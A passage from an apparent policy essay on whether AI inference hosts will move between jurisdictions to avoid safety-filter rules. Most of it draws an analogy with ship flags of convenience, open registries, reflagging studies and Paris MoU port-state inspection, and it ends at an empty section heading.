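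Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results when many governments regulate at once. Countries may keep different rules and accept some arbitrage, agree on common rules, or split into separate markets that each need their own product. Or companies may apply one strict jurisdiction's rules everywhere, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Apple did this when it put USB-C charging ports on its phones worldwide after the EU required them.

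The Brussels effect looks weak for inference because a host can switch on a filter for French traffic alone. It would be stronger for requests that come through a router, because the host often can't tell where the end user is and might have to filter everyone or refuse everyone, as Anthropic did when it suspended two models in June 2026.

Lancieri and colleagues think a patchwork is most likely, with governments insisting on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data and cooperating selectively elsewhere. They most fear that countries will harmonize around the weak rules that companies want. But in their game, a company decides whether its product stays in a market, whereas an open-weight model can stay on sale through others when one host withdraws.

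### The case for competition between jurisdictions

Some writers think companies should be able to choose their regulator. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, an essay first published in July 2025, argues that competition improves governments, much as a McDonald's improves when a Burger King opens across the street. It uses the critics' phrase "flags of convenience" approvingly and recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador to AI startups.

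The listed attractions are mostly low taxes, quick incorporation and public grants. Estonia is in the EU, so the AI Act applies there. Of the four countries, only Singapore appeared as a headquarters location on OpenRouter's May list, and the best-known Singapore hosts on that list belong to Chinese developers.

A better argument for competition than the essay's examples is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work. If every country adopted the same ones, a mistake would be hard to notice and undo. Companies that leave a badly designed regime give its government a reason to fix it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* also urges governments to accept differing national rules instead of waiting for a global agreement.

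Whether competition between governments corrects weak rules depends on who those rules harm. Misuse filters mostly protect strangers rather than the customers who choose the host, and many of those strangers live in other countries. A government that attracted unfiltered hosts would gain the taxes and jobs while much of the harm fell abroad, so competition would not push it to correct the mistake. Competition should work better for rules whose effects stay within the country, such as building permits.

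Inference Magazine expects companies to find it easier to choose their jurisdiction as AI does more of the work, because software can move between data centers and employees often can't relocate. It predicts a race to the bottom wherever that choice is easy, but notes that headquarters, shareholders and the need to sell in major markets still limit companies' options. United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* likewise warns that fragmented rules encourage developers to avoid burdensome safety audits. Neither essay gives an example of a host that moved to avoid a safeguard.

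### Restriction and dependence on foreign hosts

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can push users toward foreign and less visible hosts. Most countries can't train leading models, so open weights are their main way to run advanced AI independently. If governments restrict open-weight models and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects more unauthorized use, deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies and a shift of demand to companies outside Western regulation.

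In this account, customers move to other hosts. A host in Singapore can stay where it is and gain the business that another country's rule has displaced.

Gomes's evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show people getting around restrictions, but neither measures a shift to foreign hosts, and some of the employees may have been using ChatGPT.

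Gomes expects that supervised alternatives, such as monitored cloud services at subsidized prices, would keep more users where auditors can see them, though determined evaders would still leave. Gomes prefers to keep weights open and build checks into the chips. A government that bans a model without replacing it therefore runs the greatest risk of driving users out of auditors' sight. Under the American proposals against Chinese models, users would have a partial replacement, because American developers also publish open weights.

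### Whether governments have loosened their rules

No government appears to have dropped a safeguard requirement for hosts in order to attract inference. Few such requirements existed outside China, so the fifth step of the claim remains largely untested.

The United States has come closest to deliberately loosening its rules. In January 2025 an executive order revoked several of the Biden administration's safety and transparency measures, and Lancieri and colleagues interpret the order as an invitation for AI companies to move there. But those measures mainly concerned developers and federal agencies. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules did not affect hosts that sell only model access.

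Governments compete for data centers by offering financial incentives and faster approvals. India offers a 20-year tax holiday, which could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. France is speeding up approvals for selected sites, and Britain promises some areas cheaper electricity and faster planning decisions. These incentives reduce costs without changing safeguards.

Governments have been tightening rules on the models themselves. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get government approval before sharing leading AI models abroad, though open-source releases would get it automatically, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). The same month, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Both measures concern national advantage and security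 more than misuse by ordinary customers.

A race to the bottom could also happen without any repeal. A government that fears losing data centers might never propose a filter requirement, which would be hard to distinguish from a lack of interest. But competition can also strengthen a government that approves projects quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that countries able to shorten approvals can bargain with developers, and suggest asking for clean energy, grid investment or tax commitments in return. If opening a year earlier is worth $543 million, a country with quick approvals could ask for safeguards too and still be the more profitable place to build.

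## Open ship registries and why owners use them

Few governments have required AI hosts to run safeguards, so there is little history of countries competing over such rules. In shipping, countries have competed over rules for about a century. An open registry is a national ship register that accepts foreign-owned ships, and three of them (Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands) now account for about 45% of the world's cargo capacity. According to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a statistics page from the UN trade body UNCTAD, Liberia's registry had 447 million deadweight tons (the weight its ships can carry) at the start of 2026, out of a world total of 2.5 billion. Greek companies owned 397 million tons, more than companies from any other country. Yet Greece's own registry ranked only tenth in late 2025 after losing 4.4% of its tonnage, according to the Company of Master Mariners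 of Australia's *Liberia strengthens top flag position while Singapore leapfrogs Hong Kong*.

### How a Greek ship becomes Liberian

Suppose a shipping group in Athens buys a ten-year-old bulk carrier, a ship for loose cargo such as grain or ore, and wants it to fly Liberia's flag.

The group first needs a company to own the ship. Liberia's *Maritime Law* (2013) reserves registration for ships owned by a "citizen or national" of Liberia, but a Liberian corporation counts as a national. The registry can form one within a working day, according to *Ship Registration*, a legal handbook. The Liberian Registry's *Advantages of Liberia* advertises that such a company pays no tax in Liberia, can operate from anywhere, and can have directors and shareholders of any nationality. A group that prefers a foreign company can apply for a waiver.

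Shipping groups usually create a separate company to own each ship. If a ship spills oil, the victims can sue that company, but its only asset may be the damaged ship. The company on the register is the "registered owner", and the group that controls the ship and takes the profit is the "beneficial owner".

The new company then applies to the registry. One of its officers swears an oath giving the ship's name, tonnage, age and owner, but the oath does not have to name the owner's shareholders. The company must also prove that it owns the ship, that the ship is seaworthy and that the previous register has released it. A ship more than 20 years old needs a waiver. The Liberian Registry's *Vessel Registration* page promises a same-day response to papers sent by email. The ship's home port becomes Monrovia, Liberia's capital, and its crew must paint that name on the hull even if the ship never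 goes there.

The registry's main office is in Virginia. American firms have run it on Liberia's behalf since 1948, and the current one, the Delaware-based company LISCR, took over in 2000. The Greek group pays a registration fee, a fee to LISCR and an annual tax. The Liberia Maritime Authority's *Liberian Maritime Regulations* (2024) require that the fees they set cover the office's expenses first and that the rest go to the Liberian treasury. LISCR and the treasury both earn more when more ships join.

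Liberia can register a ship without inspecting it. The owner pays a classification society, a private body that certifies ships against technical standards, to survey the hull and machinery. Under Liberian regulations, the registry must accept a current certificate from an approved society as evidence that the ship is seaworthy. For ships aged 15 or more, the registry also reviews the society's reports from the ship's last drydocking. Owners can choose among the approved societies, so a stricter society may lose customers.

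Liberian law now governs the ship's internal affairs, including labor relations, wherever it sails. Liberia has adopted the judge-made maritime law of the United States for matters its own maritime statute doesn't cover. Most technical rules come from international treaties on safety and pollution. Liberia can fine an owner up to $500,000 for breaking these rules and can suspend or cancel the ship's registration. But an owner with no unpaid debts to Liberia may move the ship to another register, so a registry that enforces the treaties more strictly than its competitors risks losing fees.

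On paper, much of the law is therefore the same under Liberia's flag as under Greece's. *Flags of Convenience* (Pieth and Betz, 2024), a critical book by two lawyers, argues that shipping has plenty of regulation but a severe shortage of enforcement.

The Greek group has moved its legal entity and left the business where it was, as Moonshot did by selling from a Singapore address. The move has more effect in shipping, because maritime treaties make the flag state (the country of registration) mainly responsible for enforcing safety, pollution and labor rules aboard. No treaty gives a similar role to the country where an AI host is incorporated.

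### The "genuine link"

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each country decide which ships may fly its flag but requires a "genuine link" between the country and the ship, a term it does not define. Vuillemey (2020), in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, gives the example of an owner who lives in the flag state and a government that effectively exercises its authority over the ship, but notes that legal scholars disagree about what the rule means. The Greek group's ship has no genuine link to Liberia under a strict reading, while under a loose one it is enough that a Liberian company owns the ship.

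Registries interpret the "genuine link" requirement loosely, and other countries can do little about it. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled on the case of the *Saiga*, a tanker that Guinea had seized while it flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The tribunal held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other countries cannot use the lack of a link to challenge a ship's registration. A country that believes a flag state is neglecting a ship may report the facts to that state, which must then investigate its own conduct.

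This weakness has a practical reason. If Greece or France could declare a Liberian registration invalid, the ship would have no nationality and no government would be responsible for it. A 1986 UN treaty would have strengthened the link through rules on the nationality of owners and crews, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect. The legal committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, is now working on guidelines for registering ships, partly to deal with fraudulent registrations. They will not be mandatory, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

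### From Panama to the second registers

Panama opened its register to foreign-owned ships in 1919. In the 1920s several American passenger ships moved there to avoid Prohibition, as Seafarers' Rights International's *History and role of the Flag State* recounts, and American cargo ships followed early in the Second World War so they could trade in the European war zone. Liberia's registry opened in 1948 under a company founded by Edward Stettinius, a former U.S. secretary of state. In *Second Registers*, a history of how the older maritime countries responded to open registries, Carlisle (2009) argues that both registries began as a kind of offshore register for the United States.

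American-owned tonnage registered in Panama and Liberia grew very rapidly in the 1950s, and Greek and Norwegian owners followed. Owners saved mainly on crews and taxes. Carlisle explains that both countries let them hire crews from anywhere in the world and charged little or no income tax on seafarers' wages or company profits. Seafarers' Rights International, which advocates for crews, also lists light oversight, limited liability through one-ship companies and simple mortgages as attractions.

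Many former colonies then set up open registries to raise revenue, including Cyprus in 1964, the Bahamas in 1976 and Vanuatu in 1981. By 2009 more than 20 countries had them, among them landlocked Bolivia and Mongolia.

The older maritime countries responded by loosening their own rules. Between 1984 and 1998, eleven of them, including Britain, Norway and Germany, created second registers. Ships in these registers flew the flag of the owner's country, an overseas territory or, in a few cases, a small associated state such as the Marshall Islands. Their owners could hire most or all of the crew abroad and usually paid less tax. Some countries also weakened the rules that guaranteed union representation.

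These governments relaxed their rules because shipowners were leaving, which is the last step in the arbitrage claim. But they mostly relaxed rules on crews and taxes. Britain's second register, on the Isle of Man, still insisted on safe and well-maintained ships.

### How far open registries have spread

Vuillemey, an economist at HEC Paris, studied why owners made these moves. The study follows 1,715 merchant ships of more than 50,000 gross tons (a measure of internal volume) that were lost at sea or broken up between 2000 and 2019. It records each ship's flag, registered owner, beneficial owner and operator every month from its construction to its end, for a total of 468,701 observations. The average ship lasted 23 years and flew 2.7 flags.

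Vuillemey measured the growth of open registries in the world fleet using UNCTAD's figures and two lists of countries. The narrower list, from the International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body that campaigns against "flags of convenience", had 35 registries in 2020. The broader list adds 15 more, including Singapore, Hong Kong and the second registers of Norway and Denmark.

| Ships | List | Share of tonnage in 1980 | Share of tonnage in 2019 |
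|---|---|---|---|
| All | Union federation | 30.4% | 55.1% |
| All | Broader | 42.2% | 75.4% |
| Container ships | Broader | 19.6% | 82.3% |
| Oil tankers | Broader | 49.1% | 71.6% |

The broader list overstates how many ships have moved to foreign registries. It counts a Norwegian ship in Norway's second register, or a Singaporean ship registered in Singapore, as having moved to an open registry. The federation's list is biased differently because it reflects the unions' judgment of labor conditions. The share held by open registries grew by at least 24 percentage points on either list, so the trend is not in doubt.

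Tankers moved to open registries early. Vuillemey suggests that their owners were reacting to the large oil spills of the 1960s and 1970s, starting with the 1967 wreck off Britain of the *Torrey Canyon*, which was itself Liberian-flagged.

### One company for each ship

Vuillemey also found that about 90% of the registered owners of 29,691 active ships of more than 10,000 gross tons had only one ship in September 2020. Before 1990, the registered and beneficial owners of the 1,715 ships in the main sample were the same company about 27% of the time. After allowing for differences between ships and between groups, Vuillemey estimates that this share had fallen by about 12 percentage points by the 2010s.

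Within the same group in the same month, a ship more than 30 years old was 5.8 percentage points more likely than a younger one to belong to a separate company. Larger ships and single-hulled ships, which are more likely to spill oil, were also more likely to have separate owners, though by smaller margins. This fits the idea that groups try to limit their liability for the ships most likely to cause damage. But separate companies also make ships easier to sell and mortgage, and older ships have had more time to change hands.

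Another test uses detentions, orders that keep a ship in port until its owner deals with serious defects. A detention suggests that a ship may cause expensive trouble, and Vuillemey argues that the exact timing of detentions is close to random because inspectors examine only some ships. In the three months after a detention, a ship's chance of changing registered owner rose by 1.7 percentage points, a large increase given that the sample's averages imply a change in only about 2.5% of three-month periods.

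Some of those changes were ordinary sales, because the chance of a new beneficial owner also rose, by 1.0 point. The 0.7-point difference roughly measures how often groups moved a ship into a new company while keeping control. It is about as large as the statistical error on either estimate, so the evidence that they do this is weak. Detentions are also not fully random, since a ship in declining condition is more likely both to fail an inspection and to be up for sale.

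AI hosts could use the same ownership pattern without changing country. A host that put its least filtered service in a separate company with few assets would limit what a court could take from it, and the law of almost any country would allow this.

### When ships change flag

The share of ships in open registries could rise without any ship changing its flag if new ships and new owners chose open registries from the start. To account for this, Vuillemey compared each ship with itself in different decades and allowed for differences between beneficial owners. A ship was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to fly an open flag in the 2010s than before 1990, depending on the list of open registries used. Owners therefore moved existing ships, but the increase across the whole fleet was at least about twice as large, and Vuillemey accepts that some of it came from changes in the fleet's ships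 and owners.

This comparison is flawed because a given ship is always older in a later decade, and Vuillemey did not control for age in this regression. It therefore can't distinguish a change in the industry from a habit of moving ships to open registries as they get old.

The next test, which does control for age, examines whether owners are more likely to switch a ship from a traditional flag to an open one when freight rates are low and they most need to cut costs. Vuillemey measured freight rates with the Baltic Dry Index, a daily average of the price of shipping bulk cargo on major routes. Owners switched more often when the index was low, and the effect was statistically significant in three of four versions of the test. On the broader list, a fall of 1,000 points in the index was associated with a rise of about 0.17 percentage points in the monthly chance of a switch, or about two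 percentage points over a year.

However, all ships face the same index in a given month, so the test's 227,758 observations contain at most 228 different values of it. Vuillemey did not include year effects, which would have controlled for anything else that changed from year to year. Slumps also force some owners to sell, and this version of the test does not distinguish a group that reflags its own ship from a buyer who changes the flag after a purchase.

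Vuillemey's best attempt to isolate cost pressure uses shipping groups that lost a ship at sea. Bad weather and crew errors make the timing of a loss hard to predict, and a loss should leave the group short of money. If owners use open registries to save money, the group should then reflag some of its other ships. The test compares each ship with itself over time within the same group and controls for year effects, so it avoids several problems of the freight-rate test.

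The result is weak. In the three months after a loss, the chance that a group's other ships changed flag rose by 0.9 percentage points, and the chance that they moved to an open registry on the union federation's list rose by 0.5 points. Both increases are significant only at the 10% level, so results this strong would appear about one time in ten if losses had no effect. The increase for the broader list was 0.1 points and not significant. Vuillemey suggests that too few ships still flew traditional flags for an effect to be detectable there.

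Vuillemey tested five outcomes after a loss, including changes of name and operator. If the five were independent and losses affected none of them, at least one would still be significant at the 10% level about 41% of the time. The assumption about money is also doubtful, because owners normally insure their ships and a loss may bring a payout. A group might reflag for another reason, such as bad publicity.

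### Flags with fewer treaties

Vuillemey then checked whether ships move to flag states with lighter obligations, by counting how many IMO conventions each flag state had ratified. On average, each new flag state had ratified fewer than the one before. For conventions on liability, such as who pays for an oil spill, the share ratified was 18 percentage points lower for a ship's last flag than for its earliest flags, and 5.5 points lower for the flag before last. The drops were smaller for conventions on the environment, technical standards and workers.

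The decline is clear mainly for a ship's last two flags, and much of the final drop comes from ships that changed flag just before scrapping. Vuillemey also counted ratifications as of August 2020 for every year in the sample, which credits a ship that joined Liberia's register in 1985 with treaties that Liberia ratified decades later. Ratification also doesn't guarantee enforcement. Liberia was the first country to join the Maritime Labour Convention, which sets minimum working conditions for seafarers, but that doesn't show how often anyone checks those conditions.

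### Taxes, wages and service

Vuillemey concludes that evading regulation and liability is a dominant motive for using open registries. The tests support only the broader conclusion that owners change flags partly to cut costs. Registering in Liberia can reduce an owner's tax bill, wage bill and exposure to strict enforcement at the same time, and the tests don't separate these effects. Even the treaty counts do little to separate them, because countries that have ratified few conventions on one subject have usually ratified few on the others.

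The freight-rate result is some evidence against income tax as the main motive. A company that makes little profit in a slump owes little income tax, so it gains little by changing flags then to avoid it. Crew wages are due whether or not the ship earns money, so the wish to cut them would explain reflagging in a slump at least as well as safety rules do.

In the mid-1990s the Isle of Man's ship register charged a single fee of £375, plus the cost of a survey, and no income or annual tonnage tax. A consultant whom Carlisle cites calculated that it was the cheapest register for large tankers. Panama and Liberia charged much higher fees but had far more tonnage. According to Carlisle, many owners paid more to avoid the Isle of Man's strict safety and environmental rules.

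Owners' choice of Panama and Liberia over the Isle of Man is the best evidence here that they wanted lighter regulation for its own sake, because the Isle of Man's register was cheaper on fees and taxes despite being stricter. But that register was only about a decade old, while shipowners and their banks had dealt with Panama and Liberia since the 1940s or earlier. Fees are also a small part of the cost of running a ship, so owners may not have chosen on that basis.

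The registries prefer another explanation. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), a trade magazine article, describes the largest open registries as round-the-clock service organizations with predictable prices and good records with port inspectors. Liberia appears on the "white lists" of the main inspection agreements in Europe and Asia, and UNCTAD's figures show that its fleet has grown especially fast since 2018. A good record saves owners money by reducing delays in port. This explanation fits the recent growth of Liberia's registry better than its early growth, when wrecks of Liberian-flagged tankers were drawing criticism around the world.

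If shipowners who used open registries saved mostly on wages, AI hosts have much less to gain from moving than the growth of those registries suggests. A cargo ship needs a crew at sea all year, and an open registry lets its owner hire that crew in a low-wage country. An AI host has no comparable workforce running its machines, and the people who review its flagged accounts can already work abroad without the company relocating.

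## Port-state control and what it changed

Ships registered in Liberia or Panama still have to enter other countries' ports to load and unload. Under port-state control, a country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports and can detain them. Governments have had a right to do this since an international safety convention of 1929, but they made it routine only after they reached regional agreements, starting in Europe (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017, *Port state control inspections in the European Union*).

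### From the Amoco Cadiz to the Paris Memorandum

In 1978 eight northern European governments agreed in The Hague to check living and working conditions on foreign ships. On March 16, just before the agreement took effect, the Liberian-flagged supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany, broke into three parts and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, a German government page, attributes the wreck to a steering failure, too little monitoring of the ship's condition, poor crew training and weak safety management. As the flag state, Liberia was responsible for overseeing all of these.

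After a public outcry, the governments decided to inspect ships for safety and pollution as well, according to the European Maritime Safety Agency's page *Regional Memoranda of Understanding*. Fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control on January 26, 1982, and it took effect that July. Inspectors initially checked ships against seven international conventions, according to a 40th-anniversary account by the organization that grew out of the agreement (Paris MoU, 2022). Shipowners and classification societies were very skeptical at first, according to the trade magazine SWZ Maritime.

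The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) is an agreement between maritime authorities, not a treaty, so it does not bind its members under international law. The EU has made its provisions compulsory for member states, currently through a 2009 directive. The Paris MoU suspended Russia in 2022 and now has 27 active members, covering Canada and most of coastal Europe. Eight other regions have set up similar agreements.

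Inspectors enforce international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions, and they hold a ship to those conventions even if its flag state never ratified them. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024) requires EU countries to treat such a ship no more favorably than others and, in most cases, to inspect it in more detail. The moves Vuillemey found toward flag states with fewer ratified conventions therefore bring little relief from safety rules for ships that trade with Europe. Their owners can still save on taxes and wages, because inspectors do not enforce income tax or European pay levels.

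### How inspectors choose ships

Until 2011 each member aimed to inspect 25% of the ships that called at its ports, so a ship might face inspection in several countries or in none. Members now aim together to inspect every ship that visits the region, according to *New Inspection Regime* (2010), a guide to the change by the shipowners' insurer UK P&I Club. How often they inspect a ship depends on its risk, which a shared database called THETIS recalculates daily. The table shows the points that count toward a high-risk rating, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*.

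| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the black list, "medium risk" band | 1 |
| Flag on the black list, any higher band | 2 |
| Certifier with a poor record | 1 |
| Shipping company with a poor record | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

A ship with five or more points is high-risk and is due for inspection six months after its last one. The interval is 36 months for low-risk ships and 12 months for all others. To qualify as low-risk, a ship needs a white-listed flag whose government has undergone an IMO audit, a highly rated certifier and company, and few defects at recent inspections.

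Suppose the Greek group's bulk carrier is now 13 years old. Under the Liberian flag it has three points, two for its type and one for its age, so it is due for inspection every 12 months, or every 36 if it meets all the low-risk conditions. Vanuatu is in one of the higher bands of the black list, so moving the ship there would add two points and make it high-risk. Over three years, the owner could then expect about six inspections instead of three, or instead of one if the ship had qualified as low-risk.

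Some events make a ship due for inspection at once, such as a collision on the way to port, suspension by its classification society for safety reasons, or a report from another member. Members must inspect every ship that is due, with some exceptions. The 2024 directive lets EU countries miss up to 10% of these ships, and it doesn't count ships that call only at night as missed, though countries must find another way to inspect regular night callers.

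### Inspection, detention and refusal of access

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2* (2025) sets out the procedure for inspecting ships in British ports. In an initial inspection, the inspector checks the ship's certificates, confirms that the owner has fixed any defects from the last inspection, and looks over the bridge, deck, engine room, crew quarters and galley. If these checks give grounds to believe that the ship or crew falls substantially short of a convention, the inspector examines them in more detail. High-risk ships get an expanded inspection of a fixed list of risk areas, as do tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old.

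If the inspector finds defects that are clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the ship must stay in port until the owner removes the hazard. Britain charges for any inspection that ends in detention, and a detained ship earns nothing. An owner who claims compensation for a wrongful detention must prove the claim. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025*, members carried out 16,474 inspections that year, found defects in 60% of them and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18%.

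Since 2003 members have also refused entry to ships that inspectors repeatedly detain. Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* (2020) sets out the rules. A ship is banned after three detentions within 36 months if its flag is black-listed, or within 24 months if its flag is grey-listed. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least 12. A third ban becomes permanent unless the ship has a white-listed flag, a recognized certifier and a highly rated company, in which case the owner can end it after 24 months. A banned ship must pass an expanded inspection at its owner's expense before it can return.

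In July 2018, for example, Russian inspectors detained the *Little Wind*, which flew Tanzania's blacklisted flag, for the third time in 36 months. PortNews' *M/V "LITTLE WIND"* (2018) reported that the detention led to the ship's second ban from the region. Bans are rare; members imposed 19 in 2025.

A ban covers every port in the region except those of the ship's own flag state. Members publish the names of banned ships and send each ban notice to other regions and the US Coast Guard. The ban still applies if the owner changes the ship's name, flag or management. Members also have to tell each other when they learn of a new name or company.

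Owners can, however, avoid a ban by changing a ship's flag in time. A ban applies only if the ship flies a grey- or black-listed flag at its latest detention. An owner whose ship had two recent detentions could move it to a white-listed flag before the next inspection, so that a third detention would not lead to a ban. The 2024 directive, which takes effect in July 2027, removes this option by extending bans to all flags.

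### A record shared by every ship under a flag

The Paris MoU rates each flag by comparing its detentions over three years with the number expected if inspectors detained 7% of its ships. The formulas are in Paris MoU's *Explanatory note*:

black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, p is the 7% yardstick, and z is 1.645, the number of standard deviations that chance alone would exceed only about 5% of the time. The 0.5 adjusts for detentions being whole numbers. A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections get no rating.

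Inspectors examined Panamanian ships 5,731 times from 2023 to 2025. A 7% detention rate would have meant 401 detentions. The square-root term is 19.3, which multiplied by 1.645 gives 31.8, so the limits are 433 and 369. Inspectors made 338 detentions, fewer than the lower limit, so Panama is on the white list that applies from July 2026.

Panama dropped to the grey list in 2023 and was still there in July 2024, according to Kaikoumu's *Paris MoU Committee approved at its 57th meeting the 2023 inspection results* (2024). Another 31 detentions over the three years would have moved it down to the black list. A grey flag adds no risk points, but it prevents ships from qualifying as low-risk. The listing therefore burdens Panama's best-run ships, which become due for inspection every 12 months instead of every 36.

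To rank flags within the black list, officials repeat the calculation with yardsticks of 10%, 13% and so on. Vanuatu had 48 detentions in 339 inspections. That is above the 10% limit of 43 and below the 13% limit of 55, which puts it in the "medium to high" band.

A flag can make the white list with a worse-than-average detention rate, although the explanatory note describes white-listed flags as significantly better than average. Inspectors now detain about 4% of all ships, far below the 7% yardstick. Panama made the white list with a rate of 5.9%, almost one and a half times the average. Small registries need a much lower rate to make the list. South Korea had nine detentions in 219 inspections, or 4.1%, but is on the grey list because that is too few inspections to establish with enough confidence that its true rate is below 7%.

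According to Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, from July 2027 it plans to rate a certifier high only if its detention rate is below the overall average, and low if the rate is at least twice the average. The EU directive also provides for high, medium and low lists for flags. If the same thresholds apply to flags, Panama and Liberia, whose rate was 4.4%, would both be on the medium list on their 2023–2025 records, and none of their ships could qualify as low-risk. The directive also requires a low-risk ship's flag state to have ratified all the listed conventions, which gives registries a direct commercial reason to ratify them.

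Because all ships under a flag share its record, a registry that admits badly kept ships makes inspections more frequent for its other customers, some of whom may leave. This works against the pressure on registries to compete by being lenient. Registries do treat the rating as an asset. *Cyprus retains position on Paris MoU White List* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that a shipping association congratulated the government when Cyprus kept its place on the list in 2026, but a publicity statement can't show whether Cyprus turned any ships away to protect its record.

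### The next inspection

The best-known estimate of how an inspection affects a ship comes from Sweden. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used 4,080 records from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001, including 874 cases where one inspection of a ship could be compared with the next. Inspectors reported 63% fewer defects at the second inspection.

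Inspections plausibly caused much of this large drop, since owners have to fix the defects and inspectors check that they did. But the comparison has no group of similar uninspected ships. A ship that does unusually badly once will tend to do better the next time anyway, because some of the bad result was chance. The 874 cases also include only ships that inspectors examined again in Sweden. Owners who expected their ships to fail may have scrapped them or sent them elsewhere, which would make the remaining ships look better.

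A region's average inspection results can get worse even if each inspection helps. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) covers 42,071 inspections by 18 countries around the Indian Ocean. The average number of defects per inspection rose from 2.3 in 2002 to 3.4 in 2008, and the detention rate rose from 5.6% to 10%. The ships may have deteriorated, or inspectors may have become stricter or better at choosing which ships to board.

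### Strict and lenient ports

Inspectors use their own judgment, so the same ship can pass in one port and fail in another. *The Global View on Port State Control* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) compared the chance of detention across several inspection regimes and concluded that the differences mostly reflected the port states and how they treated defects, and not necessarily a ship's age, size, flag, certifier or owner.

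Some of the difference between ports comes from the ships that visit them. In the Indian Ocean data, safety and fire equipment accounted for 31.8% of the defects inspectors found in Australia but 13.6% in India, a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap fell to about four points after Mejia and colleagues adjusted for the ships' age, type, flag and certifier.

Port inspections still differed between EU countries after the 2009 directive made the rules binding. Graziano and colleagues analyzed 32,206 inspections in 25 European countries from 2014 and 2015. After they controlled for ship characteristics, countries still differed significantly in how often inspectors found a defect and how often they detained a ship. The size of the inspection team was related to the number of defects and detentions, while inspectors' professional backgrounds were less consistently related to the kinds of defects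 they found. The European Commission supplied the data on condition that countries stayed anonymous, so the study can't show which ones were lenient.

Shipowners have a reason to choose ports with weak enforcement, a practice called "port shopping". Ports also compete for business, so they could start a race to the bottom, as registries did. The Paris system limits this by giving each member country a quota of inspections and sharing the results, so that a ban from one member applies in all of them, but differences in judgment remain. The need to deliver cargo to its buyer probably limits port shopping more than the rules do.

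Graziano and colleagues' data also show how far a flag's record predicts the result of an inspection. The table compares it with age.

| Ships | Share of inspections | Average defects | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-listed flag | 91.2% | 2.1 | 2.7% |
| Grey-listed flag | 4.3% | 4.0 | 8.8% |
| Black-listed flag, medium risk | 2.9% | 5.7 | 12.1% |
| Black-listed flag, medium to high risk | 1.6% | 8.1 | 15.7% |
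| Up to 5 years old | 16.5% | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| 30 years or older | 12.5% | 4.5 | 8.5% |

Ships under black-listed flags were about four to six times as likely to be detained as those under white-listed flags, though this is partly circular because past detentions put flags on the black list. White-listed flags still accounted for about 72% of all detentions because they had so many more ships. An inspector who looked only at flags would therefore miss most of the dangerous ships. In the doctoral thesis *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety* (2007), Knapp similarly concluded that flag is only one of many useful variables and recommended adding data such as changes of owner and certifier.

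### Fewer defects and safer ships

Port-state control is meant to prevent accidents, and defects are only an indirect measure of accident risk. The largest test of the link between inspections and accidents is Knapp and Franses (2007), *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*. They combined 183,819 inspections from several regimes over six years with casualty records from three sources (about 11,000 casualties, according to Knapp's thesis) and used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of a casualty varied with inspections.

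Knapp and Franses found a measurable effect of inspections on very serious casualties (sinkings, deaths and severe pollution), but not on serious or less serious ones. Their study is better evidence than the Swedish one that inspections matter for safety, because it measures accidents directly. It also suggests that a 63% fall in defects doesn't imply a fall in accidents anywhere near as large. Inspections may have no effect on lesser casualties, or poor records may hide one, since owners have less reason to report a small fire than a sinking.

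Such studies are subject to selection bias. Inspectors deliberately pick risky ships, so the ships they inspect most may have more accidents than others even if the inspections help. Controlling for age, type and flag reduces this bias but can't remove the effect of anything the inspectors noticed that isn't in the data.

Mejia and colleagues, who believe that port-state control played a major part in reducing accidents, list three further obstacles to proving it. Casualty data are poor, it is hard to connect an accident's cause with defects found in an earlier inspection, and nobody can record the accidents that an inspection prevented. Deterrence is also hard to measure, because an owner who repairs a ship before it reaches Rotterdam for fear of detention may make it safer, but inspectors will record only a ship with no defects.

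Owners can also learn to satisfy an inspector without making the ship much safer. In autumn 2025, Paris MoU members ran a campaign of checks on ballast water, which ships take on for stability and which can carry invasive species between seas. Most ships had the required plans and certificates, but Paris MoU (2026) reported that inspectors often found that the treatment equipment did not work properly or that crews did not know how to use it.

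### Changing flags and avoiding ports

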